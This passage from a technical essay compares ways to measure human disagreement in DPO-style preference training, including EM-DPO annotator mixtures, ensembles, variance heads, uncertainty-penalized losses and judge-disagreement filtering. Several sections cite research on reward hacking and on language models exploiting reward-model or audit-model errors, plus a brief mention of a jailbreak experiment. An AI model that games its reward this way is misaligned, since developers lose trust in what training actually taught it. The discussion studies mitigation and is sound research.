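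The evidence for that link is thin. Chen, Zhao and colleagues simulated rankings with a known dispersion, recorded the top and bottom item in each, and found that an entropy estimate matched the true dispersion. But that estimate used the entropy of the simulated choices, whereas with real prompts the entropy comes from a language model's word predictions.

The paper also lists prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data at both ends of the scale. Prompts with high estimated dispersion include requests for ocean activities and for ways to reuse old magazines, and a question about why cartoon characters have four fingers. Prompts with low dispersion include a question about which city the Summer Palace is in and an instruction to capitalise every word of a reply. These examples separate open-ended prompts from closed ones quite well, but people may not disagree much over ocean activities, even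 though there are hundreds of reasonable answers.

The opposite error, low entropy despite disagreement, is probably more serious for value-laden questions. A model that has learned a stock refusal can predict the wording almost perfectly, so its entropy along that refusal is low even if annotators are sharply divided over whether it should have refused.

MallowsPO seems to work as a way to weight training data. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and $\beta = 0.1$, GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of ordinary DPO 57.7% of the time on the dialogue data, and 53% to 54% of the time on two other datasets. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figure for the dialogue data was only 50.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained about half a percentage point on AlpacaEval 2. Giving closed questions more weight might produce gains like these even if the index doesn't track disagreement. Chen, Zhao and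 colleagues leave the reason for the improvement to future work.

A developer could calculate the same entropy from the DPO-trained model, whose probabilities do depend on the votes, but it would be high for an exact tie and nearly as low for a 60-40 split as for a consensus. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses and $\beta$ is 0.1. After ideal training, the entropy of the choice between them is 1 bit for a 50-50 vote, 0.12 bits for a 60-40 vote, and almost zero for a 75-25 vote.

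A researcher could test the index against people with little work by calculating it for MultiPref's prompts and measuring its divergence AUROC, first on all the prompts and then on only the open-ended ones. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5 on the open-ended prompts, the index would be detecting open-endedness.

### Inferring types of annotator

A more promising approach trains several DPO policies, one for each type of annotator, even when nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type. Chidambaram and colleagues call their method EM-DPO, after expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden groups. It requires a record of which votes came from the same person, but no other information about the annotators.

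The developer chooses a number of types $K$ and makes $K$ copies of the starting model. Training then alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each annotator $i$ is to belong to each type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j \sigma\big(m_k^{ij}\big)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l \prod_j \sigma\big(m_l^{ij}\big)}.$$

In this formula $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of people of type $k$, and $m_k^{ij}$ is policy $k$'s margin in favour of the response that annotator $i$ chose in their $j$-th vote. The second step trains each policy $k$ with the DPO loss, weighting annotator $i$'s votes by $\gamma_{ik}$, and resets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators. If the policies started out identical, each annotator would be split equally among the types and the policies would never separate, so Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough clustering of the annotators.

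Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, each with its own policy. For one annotator's three votes, the first policy gives the chosen responses probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the second gives 30%, 40% and 50%. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator has an 85% chance of being the first type. With only the first vote, the chance would be 73%. More votes per person make the assignment more certain.

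Chidambaram and colleagues use the policies for personalisation and for training a fairer single model, but the policies also give a natural measure of disagreement. For a new pair of responses, each policy has a margin $m_k$, and the predicted vote share and the variance between types are

$$\bar p = \sum_k \eta_k\,\sigma(m_k), \qquad V = \sum_k \eta_k\big(\sigma(m_k)-\bar p\big)^2.$$

This can distinguish the two 60-40 pairs from the earlier example. In pair A, where everyone is nearly indifferent, both types have a 60% chance of choosing the first response, so $V$ is zero. In pair B, 60% of people belong to a type that chooses the first response 98% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a type that chooses it 3% of the time. The vote share is still 60%, but $V$ is 0.22. If people within each type are alike, Saravanan and colleagues' measure of persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is exactly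 $4V$, which is 0.87 for pair B.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population values one response at 6 and another at 1, while the other half values them at 3 and 9. The two types have margins of 5 and −6, and the first response gets 49.8% of the vote. An ordinary DPO policy that matched this vote exactly would have a margin of about −0.01, almost the same as if everyone were indifferent. This also differs from the average of the two types' margins, −0.5, which would predict a 38% vote for the first response. Separate policies for the two types would reveal the conflict.

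The spread has to be computed from margins rather than from each response's implicit reward, because the implicit reward leaves out a prompt-dependent term, $\beta\log Z_k(x)$, that differs between types. Suppose both types value response A at 1, but one values response B at 0 and the other at 3. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.07 for the first type and −1.93 for the second. The types then appear to disagree about A, although they differ only in how they value B. A's margins over B, 1 for the first type and −2 for the second, are correct.

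### How well the types come out

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators. One experiment used short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy", and three artificial personalities that liked different traits. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each simulated person voted only once, and chose either between two phrases or among three. The table gives each personality's accuracy with whichever trained policy suited it best:

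| Training | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One policy per personality, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The single policy is close to guessing for the two opposed personalities because their votes cancel out. Knowing each person's type fixes most of the problem. EM-DPO recovers a little of that gain when people choose among three options, and hardly any when they choose between two. This case is deliberately hard because one binary vote per person can't identify hidden types.

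The other experiment simulated 1,500 training users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 binary votes per person. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO policy and 74.0% for separate policies with the countries known. Knowing the countries added only one point over the single policy, so EM-DPO had little room to improve accuracy.

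The design of that experiment also shows that a spread between types can miss firm disagreement within a type. Each simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, with a fresh draw for each person and question. Real Mexicans who oppose it would probably oppose it again next week, and might hold related views on policing. In the simulation, all differences within a country are random noise. Any mixture with too few types has the same problem, because firm disagreement within a type looks like indecision. $V$ is therefore more likely to understate disagreement than to overstate it, as long as the types are well estimated.

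Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum and that the result can depend on how the clusters are initialized. Existing data might still be enough for a real test. MultiPref's 189 annotators cast about 40,000 votes, or roughly 210 each. A researcher could fit the types on some pairs and check whether $V$ is higher on held-out pairs where the votes split.

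They also use the type-specific rewards to calculate each type's regret, which is how much lower its expected reward is under a given policy than under its own. They then train a single policy to keep the worst regret low. On the polling data, the worst regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. A developer can see from each type's regret which group loses out and by how much, which is what was needed in the Pell Grant example. The final policy again has only one implicit reward, so anyone who wants to inspect the disagreement has to keep the type-specific policies too.

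### Mixtures without annotator identities

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar mixture but assigns each vote, rather than each annotator, to a policy. If two equally weighted policies give the chosen response probabilities of 80% and 60%, the first gets 57% of the responsibility for that vote. The mixture weights can be fixed, or a small network can set them from the prompt or information about the user.

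Without user information, a mixture of DPO policies is a weak basis for measuring disagreement. The loss compares the votes only with the mixture's predicted vote share, so the votes on a single pair can't determine $V$. Differences between the policies must come from their starting points and from patterns across many prompts.

Bohne and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One experiment trained three output heads on film reviews, with preferences based on positive sentiment, informativeness or correct grammar. The heads became somewhat specialised, with one scoring 0.72 for sentiment and the others 0.62 and 0.63. The researchers also report the average responsibilities as evidence of separation, but these had moved only from 0.33 to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. In a second experiment, the policies separated book reviews from film reviews. The hidden groups in these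 tests are scoring criteria and review topics, so they resemble the two labelling instructions in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment more than they resemble people with different values.

Sharing one network means a mixture needs far fewer computing resources. Three heads on one copy of GPT-2 improved on ordinary DPO for sentiment and grammar, but not for informativeness. Three separate copies did better than the shared version on all three measures, most clearly on grammar, where they scored 0.47 against 0.24.

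### Several policies with known differences

If the developer already knows which groups to compare, there is no need to infer types. They can run DPO once per group and compare the margins. They can also run it several times on the same data with different random seeds, as with an ensemble of explicit reward models. For $M$ policies with an average margin $\bar m$, the spread in either case is

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(m_j-\bar m\big)^2.$$

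The spread is computed with the same formula in both cases, but the policies differ for different reasons. Policies with different seeds are trained on the same votes, so their spread measures epistemic uncertainty, as in an ordinary ensemble. Policies trained on different groups can also differ because the groups disagree. If one group favours the first response by 80 to 20 and an equally large group favours the second by 60 to 40, their policies should reach margins of 1.39 and −0.41, and more data makes that difference clearer.

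Seeds may be even less informative for DPO than for explicit reward models, which usually have a reward head with random starting weights. A DPO policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so every member of the ensemble begins with an implicit reward of zero for every response. The members differ mainly in the order of their training examples, plus some random starting weights if the developer trains adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. If the members stay very similar, their spread will be small even on unfamiliar questions, and they will tend to share any error caused by the wording of a response.

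The last row of the personality table is evidence for the group approach, but two of those groups were opposites by construction and everyone in a group was the same. Real groups overlap, and the Meta team's survey found wide variation in values within each of its five countries, so training one policy per country would miss much of the disagreement. Similarly, if men and women both split 60 to 40 the same way on a question, their policies will agree perfectly.

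Groups can also appear to disagree when they don't, because each group's policy is trained on a different and smaller set of votes. A useful control is to divide the annotators at random, train a policy on each half, and compare the margins. If the random halves differ by 0.5 on average and urban and rural annotators differ by 0.6, very little of the difference comes from where people live. Changing only the seed is not an adequate control because the sample of votes stays the same.

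### A head or probe on the DPO model

The least compute-intensive way to add a spread is to train a small extra layer on the DPO model's hidden states, its internal representation of the prompt and response. This layer could be a variance head, which would output a standard deviation $s$ for each response, as a Gaussian head does, but no mean. With the DPO margin $m$ between two responses and their standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted vote share is $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}\big)$.

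Such a head can't learn much about disagreement from ordinary votes. Suppose the developer freezes the DPO model and its margins already match the vote shares. Fitting a 60-40 pair, which has a margin of 0.41, requires a combined standard deviation of 1.60, while a 90-10 pair, with a margin of 2.20, requires 1.71. The head would therefore learn almost the same spread for a contested pair as for one with broad agreement.

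If the DPO model is overconfident, the head can learn a spread. For a pair with a margin of 2 and a 60-40 vote, the combined standard deviation has to be 7.9. That corrects the forecast of the vote, but a well-calibrated margin would give the same forecast without any spread. Training the head and the margin together doesn't solve the problem either, because the votes then don't determine their common scale.

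The head needs labels that record more than the winner, such as ties and ratings of preference strength, which helped Zhang and colleagues' explicit Gaussian model. A linear probe is simpler. It is trained on pairs with several votes to predict directly from both responses' hidden states whether annotators will split. Training the same probe on the reference model's hidden states would show whether DPO contributes anything. If that probe does equally well, the information about disagreement came from the reference model and the new labels.

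Once the developer adds a variance head, it is hard to say that DPO still avoids an explicit reward model. The head is trained separately and predicts the width of a score distribution from a prompt and a response. Dorka's quantile model also consists of trained layers on a frozen language model, and Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward heads share a frozen network. The main difference is that DPO trained the network under the variance head to write responses. A probe that predicts only whether people will disagree is a classifier rather than a reward model, but it is still an extra model trained to detect disagreement.

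This weakens the argument for a separate reward model without showing that DPO's own rewards are enough. The developer may need an explicit component, but it can be a single layer with a few thousand weights. The language model already computes the hidden states while it writes a response, so checking its own output takes almost no extra computation. Further training changes the hidden states, though, so the developer may then have to refit the head or probe.

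### What each method needs

| Method | What the spread reflects | Labels needed | Main extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MallowsPO index | How predictable the wording is | None | One pass over the data | Simulated rankings, example prompts, win rates |
| EM-DPO | Differences between inferred types | Several votes per person, or choices among three | One policy per type, retrained in each round | Simulated annotators |
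| DPO with several seeds | Model ignorance | Ordinary votes | One policy or adapter per seed | Indirect, from explicit ensembles |
| DPO for each group | Differences between known groups | Votes with group membership | One policy or adapter per group | Simulated personalities |
| Head or probe on a DPO model | Depends on the labels | Vote splits, ties or strength ratings | One small layer | Indirect, from heads on other networks |
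| Distributional reward model | Predicted variation in scores | Votes, ideally with ties and strength | One explicit model | Divergence AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 on human votes |

The bottom row has the best evidence, although an AUROC of 0.65 is weak. In principle, EM-DPO and group policies can distinguish a firmly divided population from an indifferent one because their data link votes to people or groups. A distributional reward model trained on anonymous votes can't do this, but an explicit model could if it used the same links.

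Shirali and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for each type of user, and these models could be implicit. If everyone of one type has the same reward function, ordinary DPO on that type's votes should recover its reward margins, given enough data. The developer could then average the margins across types, though training a single policy on the averages would take another stage.

The stronger reason to prefer explicit reward models here is that they need less memory and compute. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so four type-specific policies and a reference model take 80. Adapters remove most of that storage, but scoring a pair still takes ten passes, because each of the five models must run on both responses. An explicit reward model with four heads on one network needs two passes.

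## Whether the diagnostic has to be part of training

The argument for keeping an explicit reward model combines three separate claims: developers should record disagreement, they should train a model to predict it, and they should use that model's scores as the reward when training the language model. But a developer can store every vote without fitting a model to the votes, and can fit a model without using its scores as a reward.

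Being able to inspect disagreement is a good reason to record it, and to predict it where votes are missing, but a weaker reason to train a language model against the prediction. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the developer has to reduce each predicted distribution to its mean, a low quantile or some other summary. The language model learns from that number and does not store the spread. Anyone who wants to inspect the spread later has to run the reward model again, which they could do just as easily for a language model trained with DPO.

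A better argument for using one distributional model as both the reward and the diagnostic is that its scores show what the developer was training the language model to do. A separately fitted model describes the annotators, and DPO may have learned something else from the same votes. But the developer can also calculate DPO's implicit reward, and because a language model can behave differently from what its reward favoured, someone has to test its responses in either case.

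### Reading the votes and predicting them

For pairs that several people have judged, the votes are better evidence of disagreement than any prediction, and they take little effort to keep. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation research, argues that replacing votes with a majority label silences minority views on subjective questions such as what counts as toxic. If the records also identify annotators or their groups, a developer can check whose views the majority label leaves out. *MixDPO* (2026), which adds variation in preference strength to DPO, reports that overall alignment scores can hide differences between subgroups because frequent comparisons dominate the total.

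*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that a split among only a few votes may still be a mistake, in discussing a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three labels each. Inconsistent annotators can also bias the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. An apparent dispute over harm may therefore partly be a difference between consistent and inconsistent annotators.

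Existing votes don't cover new prompts or new responses, but a developer can collect more. To audit a finished language model, they could sample 200 of its responses to value-laden prompts and ask 25 people to rate each one. That takes 5,000 judgments, about a sixth as many as Infinity-Chat contains.

A distributional model is useful when there are too many responses for people to judge. The developer could fit it to pairs with several votes, run it on the rest of the dataset, send the pairs with the widest predictions to more annotators, and then train with DPO on the improved labels. Only about a fifth of the pairs sent back may be contested, as in the earlier estimate for MultiPref. Detectors this weak are better suited to auditing than to training, because a false alarm in an audit adds only a few unnecessary votes, while one in the reward could push the language model away from a response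 that nobody minds.

The developer can also run an audit-only model on responses from the DPO-trained language model. Its predictions may be unreliable if those responses differ a lot from its training data. But unlike reinforcement learning against the audit model, DPO does not reward the language model for exploiting the audit model's errors. The language model can still come to exploit them, though more slowly, if the developer keeps changing the DPO training data until the audit model predicts no disagreement.

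The main advantage of putting the spread in the reward is that it can affect responses as the language model writes them, including responses unlike any in the dataset, which a fixed set of DPO pairs can't do. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines a quantile reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Part of the paper's evaluation measures the reward model's accuracy on the half of the examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. This tests whether the uncertainty identifies the model's errors, but not whether it matches disagreement among people.

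| | New prompts | Responses written during training | Auditing the trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote records** | Need new votes | Need new votes, usually too slowly to guide training | People can judge a sample directly |
| **Audit-only model, then DPO** | Predicts disagreement | Can flag freshly sampled pairs for more votes | Can score many responses, with errors |
| **Distributional model as the reward** | Predicts disagreement | Can change the reward immediately | Can score many responses, but training may have exploited its errors |

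Giving up DPO to keep the spread in the reward could also make the language model worse. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on the same data, using a combined objective for toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO's effect was about eight times as large as GRPO's for toxicity and nearly three times as large for emotional awareness. This is only one comparison, and other tasks might favour reinforcement learning, but the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning shouldn't depend on the spread alone.

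### Putting uncertainty into the DPO loss

A developer can also let an explicit model influence DPO without running reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. Both start from the usual goal of earning a high reward without moving far from the reference model, but lower the reward of a response $y$ according to its uncertainty $u(y)$.

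The simpler version replaces the reward $r$ with $r-u$. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big).$$

If the implicit rewards are equal and the chosen response is 0.8 more uncertain than the rejected one, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to 0.31. But if both responses are equally uncertain, the two uncertainty terms cancel and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, even if both responses divide people.

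To avoid this cancellation, the second version multiplies the reward by $e^{-u/T}$, where $T$ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(e^{u(y_w)/T}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-e^{u(y_l)/T}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels exactly, because its coefficient differs between the two responses. Houliston and colleagues treat $Z(x)$ as close to 1, which makes its logarithm close to zero.

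When both responses are equally uncertain, this loss is DPO with a larger $\beta$. If the factor is 1.69, for example, a $\beta$ of 0.6 becomes about 1. This makes the first updates on the pair larger, even though the aim is to weaken them. The loss also levels off sooner, so the updates become smaller than in ordinary DPO, but only after the implicit margin passes about 1.

To test both versions, the researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The uncertainty came from five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on 90% of the data, with an average accuracy of 67%. The ensemble also scored the trained models' responses to 500 test prompts. These are the mean scores, with the penalty at its middle strength:

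| Responses | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' chosen responses | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| Before preference training | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| DPO, subtracted penalty | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| DPO, multiplied penalty | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The multiplied penalty gave the best model scores in both columns, but the evidence is circular because the same ensemble set the penalty and scored the results. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, the ensemble scored the annotators' chosen responses below those of every model in the table, so its scores there may not match what people prefer. An ensemble like this one also mainly measures model uncertainty rather than preference disagreement.

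The method doesn't depend on a reward model, however. Houliston and colleagues note that the uncertainty could come from statistics about the preference data or from extra user labels. A developer with several votes per pair could use the votes instead, which weakens the claim that nothing simpler than an explicit reward model would work.

### Setting the strength of each pair

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to set a separate $\beta_i$ for each preference pair before training starts. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta_i$ in place of the single $\beta$.

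Three language models each rate every pair under three prompts. They estimate, from 0 to 1, how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the preference is objectively justified. The method multiplies the two numbers and converts the product to a $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.3. A safety failure with a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a $\beta$ of 0.22, while a style difference with a magnitude of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.07. For each model, the method takes the median over the three prompts, then averages the three models' $\beta$ values.

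This gives doubtful pairs a smaller $\beta$, whereas the multiplied penalty gives them a larger one, though both methods aim to reduce the influence of such pairs. At the start of training, a pair with a $\beta$ of 0.03 gets a tenth of the push that a pair with 0.3 gets. But the loss for the pair with the smaller $\beta$ also levels off more slowly, as He and colleagues recognise. Once training has changed the log-probability gap between the two responses by more than about 10, that pair gets the stronger push. Whether a doubtful pair ends up with less influence therefore depends on how long training runs.

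They tested the method on 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. For ordinary DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and kept the best.

| Language model | DPO, best single $\beta$ | Random $\beta_i$ | Three-annotator average | Best SP2DPO setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
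| Mistral 7B | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The averaged version beat random values on all three language models where both were run, so the annotations contain useful information. But it was slightly worse than tuned DPO on all three. The best setting beat DPO on two of the four models, but the researchers chose it by its score on this benchmark, from more settings than they tried for DPO, so some of that gain is probably luck.

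SP2DPO also loses information about disagreement among its annotators, because it averages their judgments. If three annotators would set $\beta$ at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.30, the average is 0.16, the same as if all three had chosen 0.16. He et al. leave reducing the influence of pairs on which annotators disagree to future work. Even with that change, the method would respond to disagreement among language models about AI-generated preference labels, which may have little to do with disagreement among people.

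A developer can also act earlier, when deciding which human labels to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) directs human labelling towards preferences that AI labels capture poorly or that the developer gives more weight. It then trains with DPO on the human labels and the remaining AI labels. This approach tries to serve people better by changing which human labels it collects, and the final training step doesn't need a distributional reward.

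### Discounting and dropping rewards

Recent work on reinforcement learning acts on uncertainty more directly. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a term that grows with uncertainty:

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the spread across an ensemble of value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the spread across annotators' rewards, and the other constants set how much each matters. Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with three trap squares, whose rewards can draw an agent away from the goal. Over the last 100 episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard agent. But its mean reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with about 166. Singha explains this as the intended result of avoiding traps. However,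 the agent still visited traps nearly three times per episode, earning 4 points each time, and the goal was worth 10 points, so a mean of 1.23 suggests that it seldom reached the goal.

This experiment used simulated annotators and no language models. The formula also works poorly with rewards whose zero point is arbitrary, as in Bradley-Terry training. Suppose response A scores 4 and response B scores 3, and the formula divides A's score by 2 and B's by 1. B then wins 3 to 2. Subtracting 5 from both original scores doesn't change any predicted vote, but now A wins −0.5 to −2. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean avoids this problem.

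Another option is to ignore responses on which judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, using two larger language models to score its responses against written criteria. When the judges' scores for a response were more than 1.2 points apart on a five-point scale, the method replaced that response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, so the response had no effect on the update.

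On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, averaging two judges gave a score of 0.307. Dropping the disputed responses, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The best version used a different pair of judges, gave more weight to the more confident one, and scored 0.364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

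The results depended on the share of responses dropped. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. It's hard to see why a 2% cut would lower the score if a 5% cut raises it, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed responses could remove a case where only one judge notices a real safety problem. Dropping them also isn't neutral on value-laden questions, because the language model keeps its existing tendency or picks one up from other prompts. The Meta team's survey found that models already lean towards secular, autonomy-minded answers. Judges may also disagree because they are unreliable. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) weights judgments by how well they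 agree across paraphrased instructions, but acknowledges that this doesn't separately identify ambiguity in the criteria or the task.

Developers can instead seek out disagreement and train on it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested this in a small DPO pilot. One group of models trained on the prompts where reward models disagreed most, and the other on a random sample of the same size. Both used the ensemble's average score to label the pairs. Across three training seeds, selecting for disagreement raised the held-out score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069).

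The pilot showed no reliable gain, but it had too few seeds for its exact test to detect one. With three seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, which was the pilot's result. Afrin and Shihab stress that this result also doesn't show that the two approaches are equivalent.

Selecting for disagreement also misses the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such errors, so a developer needs outside evidence to find them. In their test on maths problems, taking the lowest of five judges' scores, or penalising disagreement, picked correct answers about as often as taking the plain average.

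### What a lower quantile decides

On questions of fact, a developer can check whether acting on the spread produces more correct answers. On questions of value, the choice of formula also decides whose preferences count. Suppose 100 people rate three possible responses from 0 to 10:

| Response | 90 people | 10 people | Mean | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
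| Bland answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Several views | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

If the language model writes only the direct and bland answers, choosing by the mean selects the direct one, while choosing by the 5% quantile selects the bland one. The ten critics can effectively veto the direct answer, because its quantile would stay at 1 even if the other 90 raised their ratings from 9 to 10. Choosing by the 5% quantile from a Gaussian head would also select the bland answer, since the direct answer's mean of 8.2 and standard deviation of 2.4 give it a quantile of about 4.3.

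The mean counts everyone's rating equally and prevents a small group from blocking an answer that most people find much more useful, but it also lets a majority outvote people who would be badly hurt. If the ratings record how strongly people feel, a minority with strong preferences can sometimes win, as in the Pell Grant example, but ordinary votes don't record this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single-score reward model may already favour bland answers, because its Borda-style ranking tends to reward compromises.

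A lower quantile makes more sense when the harm from a bad response outweighs the benefit of a good one. The jailbreak experiment with distributional preference learning is such a case, because a harmful answer can matter more than some lost helpfulness. For ordinary questions about religion or politics, the same caution could leave most users with answers that nobody finds useful.

Presenting several views does better than the bland answer on both measures in the table. It lets users see the disagreement and judge for themselves, and selecting by the lower quantile would favor it if the language model ever wrote it. Selecting by the mean would still favor the direct answer, so a developer who wants several views may have to ask for them explicitly. Answers that present several views also take longer to read, and can make a well-established fact look like a matter of opinion. Abstaining is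 reasonable when any answer would take a side that the developer doesn't want the model to take, as when a user asks how to vote. But a refusal can also divide people, and it leaves users without help.

Developers can't tell from the ratings alone which of these is right. Suppose the direct answer explains that humans evolved, and ten people object on religious grounds. Many developers would side with the other 90. But if the direct answer mocked the faith of those ten people and the other 90 found it funny, many developers would side with the ten. Both cases could produce exactly the ratings in the table, so a distributional model that predicted the ratings perfectly would output the same spread in both cases.

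To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to know who objected and why. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) recommends estimating each group's satisfaction in one step and choosing the groups' weights in another, partly because a single language-model judge applies unstable weights. A pooled distribution of scores doesn't allow this, because it doesn't show which ratings came from which group. Raising the quantile from 5% to 15% would take the veto away from both the people who object to evolution and the people whose faith the answer mocks.
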